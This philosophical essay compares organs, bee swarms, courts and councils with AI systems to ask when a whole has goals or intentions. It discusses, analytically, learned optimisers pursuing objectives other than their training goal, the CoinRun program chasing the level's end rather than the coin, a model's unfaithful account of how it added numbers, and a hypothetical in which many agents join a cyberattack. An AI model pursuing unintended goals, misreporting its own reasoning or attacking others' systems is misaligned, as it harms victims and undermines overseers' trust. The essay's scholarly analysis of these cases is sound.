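The likenesses are real. The third helps explain why a failure in one industry can do more harm in an advanced economy than in a village where every family grows its own food. But the likenesses have little to do with goals. An oak tree meets all four conditions, so a society could meet them without intending anything.

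He then listed four differences and argued that three matter less than they seem. Societies have no definite shape, but neither do many plants. Their members are scattered, but so are the cells of some simple organisms, which live embedded in jelly. Although people can move about, a farmer or manufacturer usually works in one place, and someone else takes over when he leaves, as new cells replace old ones in an organ.

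Spencer thought the most serious difference was that in an animal only the nervous system feels, whereas in a society every member does. He tried to soften even this difference by claiming, without evidence, that labourers feel less than educated people. But he accepted that the difference remained, and he drew a political conclusion from it. He argued that the parts of an animal rightly serve the whole because the whole can be happy or miserable, but a community has "no corporate consciousness", so the state exists for the benefit of its citizens and not the other way round. Some philosophers are less sure that communities lack consciousness.

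Elwick recounts that Spencer's friend Thomas Henry Huxley had studied the same invertebrates that Spencer used as examples. Spencer saw something like a republican assembly in them, but Huxley saw a body under the authority of its brain, and he used his version of the comparison to support rule by experts. Since the two men drew opposite conclusions about government from the same animals, their conclusions probably came from something other than the animals.

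### How a swarm chooses a home

A honeybee swarm is a closer match to an animal making a decision. In spring several thousand workers leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, search for a hollow to live in. A scout that finds a good one returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, which shows other scouts where the site is and recruits them to visit it. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, they make a piping sound that prompts the rest of the swarm to get ready to fly.

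In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Seeley, Visscher and colleagues investigated how the scouts settle on one site. A scout will sometimes butt a dancer with her head and give a brief vibration, the *stop signal*. A single signal rarely has an immediate effect, but the more a dancer receives, the more likely she is to stop dancing. The researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nesting holes and gave each a choice of two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and those that visited the other with yellow, then recorded who signalled to whom.

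| Stage | Stop signals from scouts for the other box | Stop signals from scouts for the same box |
|---|---|---|
| While the swarms were choosing | 213 | 24 |
| After they had chosen | 185 | 210 |

While the swarms were choosing, the scouts for each box mainly silenced the scouts for the other. Afterwards they silenced dancers for both boxes, roughly in proportion to the number of marked scouts of each colour. In two further swarms that had only one box to consider, 26% of the dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. Four swarms is a small sample, but the results agree with one another. We don't know how a scout recognises a rival. She probably doesn't use the paint, because scouts in other swarms gave stop signals to unpainted dancers.

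A simple calculation shows why it matters which dancers receive the signals. Suppose that 50 scouts are dancing for site A and 40 for site B, that no new scouts join, and that in each round every ten scouts silence one dancer. If scouts signal only to their rivals, A loses 4 dancers and B loses 5, which leaves 46 and 35. A's lead grows from 10 to 11, and by another tenth in each later round. If scouts instead signal to any dancer they meet, the 9 signals fall on the two groups in proportion to their sizes. That leaves 45 and 36, so A's lead shrinks to 9 and its share of the dancers is unchanged.

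Seeley and colleagues got a similar result with more realistic models, which include recruitment. In these models, when the sites were equally good and scouts sent stop signals to everyone alike, the swarm got stuck with equal numbers committed to each site. When scouts aimed the signals at their rivals and sent enough of them, the swarm settled on one of the two sites at random. If one site was better by a large enough margin, the models predicted that the swarm would choose it.

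This process closely resembles a standard model of how primates make decisions, such as when a monkey judges whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. In the model, a separate population of neurons accumulates evidence for each answer. Each population inhibits the other in proportion to its own activity, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. Seeley and colleagues suggest that brains and swarms may have arrived at the same arrangement because it makes decisions reliable.

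The arrangement also explains how a whole can make a choice that none of its parts makes. The swarm can choose between the two boxes even if no scout has seen both. *Hive Minded*, which reports a separate experiment on bees collecting food, suggests that the bees giving stop signals probably did not themselves know that the food had changed in quality, although the colony as a whole responded to the change.

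Unlike the liver and pancreas, a swarm therefore has alternatives, settles on one, and then stops promoting any of them. Colonies also do well on the relocation test. But people choosing a home also take account of other things they have decided, such as where to work and when the old lease ends, and there is little sign that a swarm fits its choice of nest into any wider plan. Its likeness to a brain doesn't show that it has one, because the competition between a monkey's neurons is only part of the explanation for the answer the monkey chooses. The monkey can also want the juice that the right answer earns.

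### Three judges and a contract

Groups of people can discuss their plans and write them down, so they are better candidates for intentions than swarms are. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known account of how a group could be an agent. *Collective Wisdom* uses their account to distinguish a crowd of pedestrians, which is not an agent, from a central bank's interest-rate committee. The committee may be an agent because it has a procedure, such as voting, for forming a judgment as a group.

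A group's judgment can't always be just what most of its members think, as an example from the law professors Kornhauser and Sager (2004) shows. Three judges are hearing a claim for breach of contract, and the defendant has to pay only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and he seriously broke it (*q*).

| | Valid contract (*p*)? | Serious breach (*q*)? | Both (*p* and *q*)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
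| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. A majority thinks there was a valid contract, a majority thinks the defendant seriously broke it, and a majority thinks these are not both true. The defendant pays nothing if the court votes on the case as a whole, but he has to pay if it votes on each issue and applies the law to the results.

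Kornhauser and Sager point out that both methods give the same result in most cases. If each judge decided each issue by tossing a coin, for example, their opinions could combine in 64 equally likely ways, and the methods would give different results in only 6 of them, or about 9%. But a court has to know what to do in those cases too. According to List, Pettit has argued that this problem, which he calls the *discursive dilemma*, can arise in any group that tries to form collective judgments.

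Changing the size of the required majority doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, cite their 2002 proof that no procedure can meet certain minimal conditions and always produce consistent judgments. Roughly, the procedure must work for any consistent opinions the members might hold, count every member equally, and decide every proposition by the same rule, based only on what the members think of that proposition.

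The example of the three judges shows why these conditions conflict. Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept that *p* and *q* are not both true. A procedure that goes only by the number of supporters and treats every proposition alike must give all three propositions the same answer. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting all three, because that means denying *p* and denying *q* while affirming that both are true.

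A group that needs to be consistent therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It can, for instance, vote on *p* and on *q* and let the answer to "*p* and *q*" follow from the results. If the court does this, it holds that the defendant must pay, although two of its three judges think he shouldn't have to.

The gap between a group and its members can be even wider. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells an example of Pettit's in which three employees must decide whether to give up some pay to help fund a safety measure. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. One doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the measure would work, and the third thinks the loss of pay is too great. Two of the three accept each condition, so if they vote on the conditions separately, the group accepts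 a sacrifice that every member would vote against.

### From a group's judgment to its intention

A judgment is not yet an intention, but plans also have to be consistent with one another, and majorities can fail at this in the same way. Suppose a town council has three members and enough money for any two of three things: freezing taxes, repairing a bridge and keeping the library open. Ann wants the tax freeze and the bridge, Bashir wants the tax freeze and the library, and Carla wants the bridge and the library. Each has a plan the town can afford. But if the council votes on one proposal a month, it will pass all three by two votes to one, which is more than the town can afford.

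By Bratman's standard, an individual who intended all three while knowing they were incompatible would be making a mistake, and so would the council. To avoid it, somebody has to notice in the third month that the library doesn't fit with what the council has already decided. The council can then reopen an earlier vote, or it can close the library although two of its members want to keep it. Suppose it closes the library, hires a builder for the bridge, and turns down a sports club that asks for the same money. The decision now has the marks of commitment that were missing in the pancreas, because it has settled what the council will do, led it to look for means, and ruled out an incompatible plan.

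Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, would have denied that the council intends anything. In *Definition of Sociology*, he argued that only individual people perform actions that we can understand in terms of what they mean by them. When sociologists speak of a state or a corporation, they refer to a pattern in what individuals do. Weber allowed lawyers to treat a corporation as a person, and he stressed that a belief in the state can have powerful effects on those who hold it. But he thought there was no collective personality that could act. On his view, Ann, Bashir and Carla have intentions, including the intention to abide by the votes, and so does the clerk who hires the builder, but "the council's intention" doesn't refer to anything beyond these.

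Others doubt that the three judges tell us anything about group minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the argument and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that we expect more consistency from an individual than from a majority vote, and that the dilemma is a problem for people who design institutions. This seems right, if incomplete. Following written instructions for combining votes would produce the court's verdict too, and nobody would say the instructions had made a judgment. The dilemma shows only that *if* a group has consistent judgments, they can't always be those of the majority.

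It is harder to show that only the members intend. The builder wants to know whether the council will keep paying for the bridge, and he will learn more from its minutes than from asking each councillor what she would like. The employees' case is more striking, because the money will go towards the safety measure even though each of them opposed it. Weber can explain this by saying that the employees intend to abide by the group's decision, but he must still explain what a group's decision is. He could say that it is merely the result of a procedure. The disagreement is then about whether such a result counts as an intention if it guides later action and rules out conflicting plans.

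Whether a group can have intentions depends on which account of intention we use. There is a good case that an organised group meets Bratman's conditions. It is less clear that it meets Anscombe's, because she thought that people know what they are doing without having to observe it, and a new chairman might have to read the minutes to find out what his own council intends.

Whichever account we prefer, a group like this can reason only because its members can. Someone has to read the budget, see that it will not cover the library and raise the matter at a meeting. A liver's cells influence one another in complicated ways, but none of them can reason. So even if List and Pettit are right about courts and councils, their argument gives us no reason to think that a liver has intentions.

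### Which intentions are in doubt

The members of a society certainly have intentions, but it is doubtful whether the society itself does. Nobody seriously doubts that Carla intends to save the library, but we can wonder whether her council does. With a body, the doubt is about the parts. A woman who books an appointment certainly intends to see the dentist, but we can wonder whether her stomach intends anything. Weber noticed the same contrast. He said that a sociologist can go beyond the function that people serve in a society and understand their reasons, while a biologist can only observe what cells do and generalise from it.

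Inferences from societies to bodies, or from bodies to societies, often go wrong. A person's organs or neurons need not make decisions for her to decide, even if a company's decision comes from the decisions of its staff. The neurons need only do something simpler that contributes to her deciding, as the clerks did in the filing office. Similarly, the fact that a woman has one will and her organs have none doesn't show that a nation has a single will, or that a citizen's wishes matter only as part of it. Politicians who claim to speak for the will of the nation are relying on something like this inference from bodies. They would still have to show that the nation had a way of forming a will, and even if it had a will, the citizens would not have lost theirs.

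Genes account for some of the difference in unity. The cells of a body have nearly the same genes, but the workers in a honeybee colony do not, partly because a queen mates with several males. Two workers share on average three-quarters of their genes by descent if they have the same father, and a quarter if they do not. If *n* males father equal numbers of workers, the average is

1/4 + 1/(2*n*).

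The average relatedness between workers in a colony is 0.75 if they all have one father and about 0.29 if they have twelve. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers usually eat the eggs. So even in a colony that makes decisions much as a brain does, individuals can have conflicting interests in who reproduces. Most members of a human society are hardly related, and they cooperate because of agreements, laws, habits and fear.

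We therefore shouldn't expect citizens to sacrifice themselves as readily as skin cells, which die in huge numbers every day while their genes survive in the rest of the body. People usually need a bargain before they cooperate so closely, but that doesn't mean cells must have struck one too. Shared genes also have little to do with intention as such. Three unrelated judges can reach a judgment together, while the cells of a liver cannot, even though they are almost genetically identical.

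The plebeians could also leave, and had already done so when Menenius arrived, which gave them bargaining power. According to Livy, people in Rome were asking what would happen if a foreign war broke out while the plebeians were away. Spencer's point about replacement does not account for this. A farmer who moves away may soon be replaced, but the possibility that he will leave can affect how his landlord treats him while he is still there. A hand has no such power, because it dies if cut off. A listener who accepted the fable too readily might conclude that leaving Rome would ruin him too.

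The opposite error is to describe a failing kidney as if it had resigned or gone on strike. Strikers are able to work and choose not to, usually in the hope of better terms. A kidney that stops working because its blood supply has fallen may start again when the supply is restored, somewhat as strikers return after a settlement, but it did not choose to stop. Someone can also have intentions without being able to leave, since a prisoner who can't leave may still firmly intend to.

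Conflicts of interest are common in societies but the exception among healthy organs, though cancer and pregnancy show that they can occur within bodies. They differ from disagreements among those who want the same thing. The scouts for two nest boxes oppose each other, but every bee in the swarm needs a good nest, and the judges in the contract case presumably all want to apply the law correctly. A procedure that works well for them may work badly for people who stand to gain from different outcomes. If the scouts for one box could benefit from it however bad it was, they would have a reason to keep silencing their rivals even after the other box was obviously better.

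Hobbes, in the passage that Spencer quotes, called sedition the sickness of the state and civil war its death. A ruler who takes this literally will try to cure people who complain, when he might do better to ask whether they are right. The comparison can also mislead us when we apply the political idea of rival interests to the body. Insulin and glucagon have opposite effects on blood glucose, but they are not rivals, because neither hormone gains anything if its effect prevails.

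## AI systems: where the comparison with organs holds and where it fails

A town council can follow a plan because its members can read the minutes, notice a contradiction and raise it at a meeting. Some AI programs can now read and write minutes too, so the comparison with organs might fail for AI at the same point as for societies. But the comparison can mean different things. An engineer may be thinking of a component inside one model, while somebody who sets a hundred programs to work on one job may think of each program as an organ of the group. A complete AI system is more like a whole body than like any part of one. Evidence about one of these comparisons often doesn't apply to the others.

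### A liver and a bank balance

In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan considered whether his liver works to maximise his bank balance, and thought it plainly does not. The liver breaks down toxins and makes proteins, which helps to keep him alive, and while he is alive he can earn money. But an observer who judged only by results might conclude that the liver was working to make him rich, because without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of any change to the liver alone that would make him much richer.

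Filan was arguing against the idea that a thing optimises an outcome whenever the outcome is much better with the thing than without it. The cap on a bottle of water is a simpler counterexample, which he credits to Abram Demski. The water would spill or evaporate without the cap, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in. One suggested repair is that such things at least come from a process that was optimising the outcome. Filan replied that this would still get the relation between his liver and his income wrong. A selected-effects theorist has an easier answer, because natural selection favoured livers long before anyone had a bank account. But that answer covers only the liver's function, and Filan wanted to know what it takes for something to be optimising.

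*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* by its internal process. An optimiser searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well by a standard it represents explicitly. A chess program that compares thousands of moves is an optimiser, but a bottle cap isn't. The paper distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what it is optimised *to do*, from its goal, which is what it optimises *for*. All AI systems have a purpose in this sense, but many have no goal. For example, a network may sort photographs very accurately without searching for anything.

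The distinction matters because engineers do not write most of the rules that a modern AI model follows. Instead, a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs score better. The algorithm is an optimiser because it searches among possible settings of those numbers. It might sometimes produce a model that also searches, and that model might rank options by a different standard from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favoured genes that spread but produced people who often decide not to have children.

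By this definition the liver and the pancreas are not optimisers, because neither compares alternatives. A lymph node is harder to classify. During an infection, some of its cells mutate the genes for their antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to captured pieces of the microbe survive and multiply. This is a search among alternatives, but whether it meets the definition depends on whether a piece of microbe counts as a standard that the lymph node represents. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. They also say that when a trained network runs a search, the optimiser is the network itself, and they warn against picturing a small agent inside it.

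### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, so when it writes a poem it might look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model in a form that people can interpret more easily. Its units, called *features*, often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or the word "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues compare features to the cells of a living thing, but advise readers not to take this too literally, because features, unlike cells, can't yet be defined precisely.

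In their main example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". They traced the choice of word roughly as follows:

1. Features for the sound of "grab it" became active as the model processed the end of the first line.
2. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features influenced words in the middle of the line, including the "like" that introduced a comparison with a rabbit.
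4. They also made "rabbit" more likely as the last word.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green", the model was likely to end the line with "green", but only if they intervened at the line break. When they added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the added word 70% of the time.

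These interventions are much better evidence of planning than the activity of the features alone would be. Still, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. *What's the Plan?* later applied simpler methods to many models and found that altering a model's internal activity could change a rhyme or the answer to a question. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard. The model must represent a later word, and that representation must help cause both the word and the earlier text that makes it fit, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. By that standard, some models plan in simple cases. With couplets, they often pick a rhyme early, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

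The planning is better attributed to the model than to the "rabbit" feature. The feature does not weigh "rabbit" against "habit", work out that a comparison would lead up to that word, or write anything. All this takes many other features and the rest of the network. In Anscombe's example of the man in the shop, the feature is more like an item on his list than like the man. Similarly, the wish to move a foot belonged to the patient, not to the part of her brain that the surgeon stimulated.

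Like an organ, a component of an AI system can contribute to a plan without having one, so the comparison holds quite well in this respect. It holds less well for boundaries. A surgeon can see where a kidney ends and remove it, whereas researchers infer a system's features using an imitation of the system, and a different imitation might divide the same activity differently.

Even if the model is the planner, a planned rhyme is a very small plan that lasts for only one line. It has two of Bratman's marks of intention, since it settles how the line will end and leads the model to find words that fit that ending. But these experiments do not show whether the model would give up a conflicting plan because of it.

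### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Looking inside a system is slow and often impossible, so some researchers have tried to define agency by how a system responds to changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

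They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

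If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3. Changing the ice or the cheese changes what it ought to do.

| Situation | Chance of cheese if it tries to go right | Chance if it tries to go left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 70% | 30% | Right |
| The ice sends it the wrong way 75% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Both changes | 70% | 30% | Right |

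A mouse that learns of these changes and follows the last column is an agent by this test. The test can also help identify the mouse's goal. If its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to care about the ice. So its goal is the cheese, and its position matters to it only as a means.

Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat by itself as an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat most trained AI programs the same way. The program no longer changes once training is over, but training in a different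 environment would have produced a different program.

If we apply this step to the body, too many things pass the test. Suppose insulin raised blood glucose instead of lowering it. The pancreas would respond to high glucose by releasing more insulin, which would raise glucose further. Over many generations natural selection would favour a different response, so the pancreas together with natural selection would pass the test. But tooth enamel together with natural selection would pass too, because selection would have produced something else if hard enamel had not protected teeth. Anything with a selected function would then be part of an agent, and the test could no longer separate function from agency.

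Without that step, the result for the pancreas is still mixed. When the body's tissues respond less well to insulin, many people's pancreases gradually become able to release more of it at the same level of glucose. This looks like the pancreas adapting its policy to a change in what insulin does. But we could also say that it has followed the same policy throughout, releasing more insulin when glucose rises and increasing its capacity to do so when glucose stays high.

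*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a general form of this objection. Kenton and colleagues assume that we can separate ordinary events, such as the mouse going left, from the *mechanisms* that determine them, such as its rule for choosing. But they don't define a mechanism, and their method can find an agent in one model and none in another that describes the same causes. They accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. In 2025 David Abel and colleagues claimed more broadly that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. Some frames can still be better than others. An account of the pancreas that leaves out its gradual growth will make worse predictions than one that includes it.

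A heart with a mechanical pump is easier to judge. Surgeons sometimes attach a pump that takes over much of a failing heart's work, so each beat contributes less to the circulation. The heart keeps beating because its own pacemaker cells set the rhythm. Over some months the muscle may shrink or partly recover in response to the lighter load. We would expect the same change if the pump lightened the load in the same way but the blood it pumped never reached the rest of the body, so the heart is not adjusting to what its beats achieve.

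A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions. If someone asks a capable agent to book a meeting room and mentions that the button marked "confirm" now cancels bookings, it can book the room by telephone or email instead, without being retrained. Even if the agent is following one fixed rule, which is to act sensibly on whatever it reads, that rule covers changes that no designer foresaw, as long as someone can describe them or the agent can discover them. The pancreas can adjust to only a few kinds of change, which don't include a reversal of insulin's effect.

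The test sometimes finds agents inside a single program. In a common design called *actor-critic*, one part (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the other (the actor) chooses the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies two agents here, because the critic adjusts in order to predict accurately and the actor adjusts in order to get high ratings from the critic. If we leave out the details of how the parts interact, the method identifies one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions, but they warn against a third, which includes the critic but treats the actor as part of the environment. It would lead us to conclude that the program was not trying to affect its reward, when the two parts together clearly are. So there can sometimes be better grounds for attributing a goal to a component than there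 are for the "rabbit" feature, but we can still miss what the whole program is doing if we study only that component.

### Would it stop if the outcome were guaranteed?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test of intention. In their example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Growth is therefore what she intends. More exactly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would make some other action at least as good:

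value of what the agent does ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed.

Suppose that normal blood glucose is worth 10 to a woman with diabetes and the discomfort of an injection is worth −1. Injecting is then worth 9, and not injecting is worth 0. If normal glucose were guaranteed, not injecting would be worth 10. Because the guarantee would make not injecting the better choice, she injects with the intention of getting her glucose back to normal. Injecting also puts a used needle in the bin, but she does not intend that, because guaranteeing it would leave the value of not injecting at 0. Guaranteeing normal glucose and a used needle together would also make not injecting the better choice, so a further condition excludes the needle by allowing the guarantee to include only what it needs in order to work.

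We can't use this version on a pancreas without first assuming that it values something. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that relies only on behaviour, which tests whether the system acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They intended it mainly for AI systems, and one of their examples is a program that learned to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on towards the right. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its behaviour, so the program did not intend to get the coin, although training had rewarded it for doing so. Programs trained with coins in many places did change course.

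The pancreas passes this test easily, which counts against the test. If a doctor keeps a patient's glucose normal by other means, the pancreas releases less insulin after a meal than it otherwise would. The behavioural test therefore implies that the pancreas intends to lower glucose, and that a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it leaves the boiler off when someone lights a fire. Ward and colleagues admit that this version covers a very broad range of systems. They show that it agrees with the version based on values when a system would do the best thing for its goals under any intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The pancreas falls far short of this, since it would keep releasing insulin even if insulin had begun to raise glucose.

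We get closer to the right answer with a heart assisted by a mechanical pump. The pump maintains much of the circulation and the heart keeps beating, so the beating does not depend on whether the circulation needs it. But the heart may beat more slowly, because the loop that regulates blood pressure changes the signals it sends along the heart's nerves. If any change in behaviour counts as a sign of intention, we would have to say that the heart intends to support the circulation. A transplanted heart, with those nerves cut, would then have no such intention, though it does the same work.

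Ward and colleagues also tried their test on OpenAI's older model GPT-4. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing an aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help. In another trial they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, and carried on if the user said "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first. The pancreas does nothing like this, since the model took on a new aim because somebody had described it as a means to the original one.

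One trial shows why the test is harder to apply to language models than to organs. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or that the name may have changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. An experimenter can hold a patient's glucose steady without sending the pancreas a message, but a language model usually has to be told that an outcome is guaranteed, and the wording can affect its response in other ways.

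The two tests together exclude more systems than either does alone. The pancreas changes what it does when the outcome is guaranteed, but not when the effect of its action is reversed. A capable language-model agent can change what it does in both cases. Bratman still requires more, because a system could pass both tests without a plan that lasts beyond the present moment.

### Groups of AI agents

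Suppose three language-model agents are writing a travel guide. One can announce that it will cover the museums and leave the restaurants to the second. It can warn the third that a bridge on the map has closed. If it reads that the second agent has already written about the museum café, it can drop the café from its own plan. An organ can't do this, because it has no description of the body or of what the other organs are going to do. The pancreas and the liver work together although neither represents the other's task. A group of AI agents is therefore more like the town council than like a body, and if List and Pettit are right about councils, such a group could in principle form judgments and plans of its own.

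An agent's statements about its plans are evidence of those plans, but not proof. After Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had got the answer. It described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. Inside the model, however, one group of features had estimated that the sum was near 92 while another had computed that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. The explanation described how people add rather than how the model had added, and an agent's message about its plans could likewise reflect what a team member would say rather than what the agent plans to do.

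Suppose that a thousand agents exchanged messages during a test, and that more than half of them joined an attack on another company's computers. The numbers alone would not settle whether the group had intended the attack. Agents that run on the same model and receive similar instructions will often do the same thing for the same reason, just as thousands of people leave a stadium at the final whistle without a joint plan. Agents may also copy one another, as shoppers join a queue. We would have better evidence of a collective intention if we found that:

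- agents that had argued for another course went along with the group's decision;
- when one agent stopped working, others took over its task because the plan needed it;
- agents turned down actions that would have helped them individually because these conflicted with what the group had decided;
- the whole group stopped when it got what it was after by some other route.

An investigator could also rerun the same situation with the messages switched off. If the agents behaved in much the same way, the messages did not coordinate them.

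Agents that run on the same model may not share a purpose, even though they are more alike than the cells of a body. Cells cooperate because helping the body is almost the only way for their genes to reach the next generation. Being alike does not give programs a common goal in this way. For example, two copies of a chess program can play against each other, each choosing moves to beat the other.

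Kenton and colleagues' method does not help much with this question, because it attributes decisions to a single agent whenever they serve the same goal. In their example, a person and a robot both want to satisfy the person's preferences, and the method merges the two into one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to correct in later work. The method would also find a single agent in any group with a common goal, whether the members had agreed on a plan or had never heard of one another.

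### A system that does not keep itself going

A body's boundaries are usually clear, but "the AI system" could mean the file of numbers that training produced, a single conversation that uses the file, or an agent, which is the model together with the tools and instructions that let it act. A company can run thousands of conversations from one file and end any of them without affecting the rest. The file does nothing while it sits on a disk, so if any of these has goals, it is probably the running agent.

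The running agent does very little to maintain itself. Technicians replace its broken chips, and somebody else pays for the electricity. López-Díaz and Gershenson think this kind of difference is important. A designer or user gives a hammer its purpose, whereas the parts of an organism work to maintain the organism they depend on. López-Díaz and Gershenson call a system autonomous when it regenerates the structures that keep it going. In living things, they argue, agency begins when such a system also anticipates what may happen and adjusts in advance how it interacts with its surroundings. But they do not claim that the source of a thing's purpose is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

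Pezzulo and Levin place living things and machines on one continuum but see a large gap between them at present. Following a remark attributed to William James, they define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. Living bodies do this at many levels at once, because they consist of cells that solve their own problems and continually rebuild the whole. Current AI mostly lacks this arrangement, and a chip in a data centre, for example, does not find another way to do its job when the chip next to it fails.

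A body differs from an AI system in how it lasts and in what its parts can do, but it is less clear that this difference prevents an AI system from having goals. The patient on a ventilator is not a good counterexample to López-Díaz and Gershenson, because her cells still rebuild themselves while a machine moves the air. But if engineers gave the agent that books meeting rooms a bank account, and it earned money, paid for its own electricity and ordered its own spare parts, it would be more like an organism. It would still book the room by the same steps and for the same reasons as before, so it is hard to see why its plan would only now become a real one. The liver, by contrast, has no plans, although its cells constantly maintain themselves and it can grow back after a surgeon removes a large part of it. Since organs are better than AI systems at maintaining themselves but worse at planning,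 neither ability can be used as a measure of the other.

The other half of the objection is that an AI system only ever has the goals that people give it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that this does not stop it from being an agent. His paper is theoretical, reports no experiments, and comes from a company interested in AI assistants. He calls an agent *delegated* if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation to act for someone who can withdraw it. He calls it *autonomous* if nobody does, even if its goals first came from outside. Both kinds are agents. This agrees with how we talk about people. A solicitor who sells a house for a client did not choose the goal, but she intends to complete the sale and may put off a holiday to do it.

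Unlike a solicitor, a thermostat could not refuse the work, and it also depends on people for its goal. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises Daniel Dennett's point that we could connect the same device to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the train's speed. Nothing in the device makes it about temperature. The more ways a machine has to sense and act, the harder it is to change what it is dealing with without the machine detecting the change and responding. If somebody replaced the booking agent's calendar with a railway timetable, the agent could report that something was wrong. People assigned its goal, but they can't change that goal just by connecting the agent to something else.

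The goal a system pursues can also differ from the one it was assigned. The engineers who trained the CoinRun program rewarded it for getting the coin, but it went to the end of the level instead. Perhaps it had a goal of its own, or perhaps it had only a habit of running to the right, which would produce the same behaviour. We can't learn what it was aiming at by asking its engineers what they wanted, but we could find out more by blocking its usual route and checking whether it found another way to the end.

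## Would an organ with goals have interests or moral status?

A kidney can keep its own blood flow steady, so on some accounts it has a goal, although it has no intentions. Someone might think that having a goal is already enough to make it matter morally. The reasoning would go like this:

1. An organ has goals.
2. Anything with goals can be benefited or harmed, because events can help or hinder it in reaching them.
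3. Anything that can be benefited or harmed has interests.
4. Interests count morally.
5. So an organ counts morally for its own sake, and not only because somebody needs it.

Few people would accept the conclusion. A surgeon who removes a child's infected tonsils considers the risks to the child but not to the tonsils. But philosophers who reject the conclusion disagree about which step of the argument is wrong.

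The first step is true of some organs at most, since a heart can do its job without regulating anything. The second step looks doubtful if a goal is only an outcome that feedback keeps a system moving towards. A target-seeking torpedo has a goal in this sense, and reaching it destroys the torpedo. Jamming its guidance system would make it miss and leave it intact, but it is hard to say whether that would harm or benefit the torpedo.

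### Interests without feelings

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that only things with interests could have rights. He thought that interests consist of desires and aims, which require at least some rudimentary belief or awareness. A car needs oil and a tree needs water to keep going, but Feinberg denied that either has an interest in getting what it needs. By the same reasoning, damage to a kidney may be terrible for the patient, but the kidney has no interest in avoiding it. Feinberg therefore rejects the third step, at least if "harmed" means no more than "damaged".

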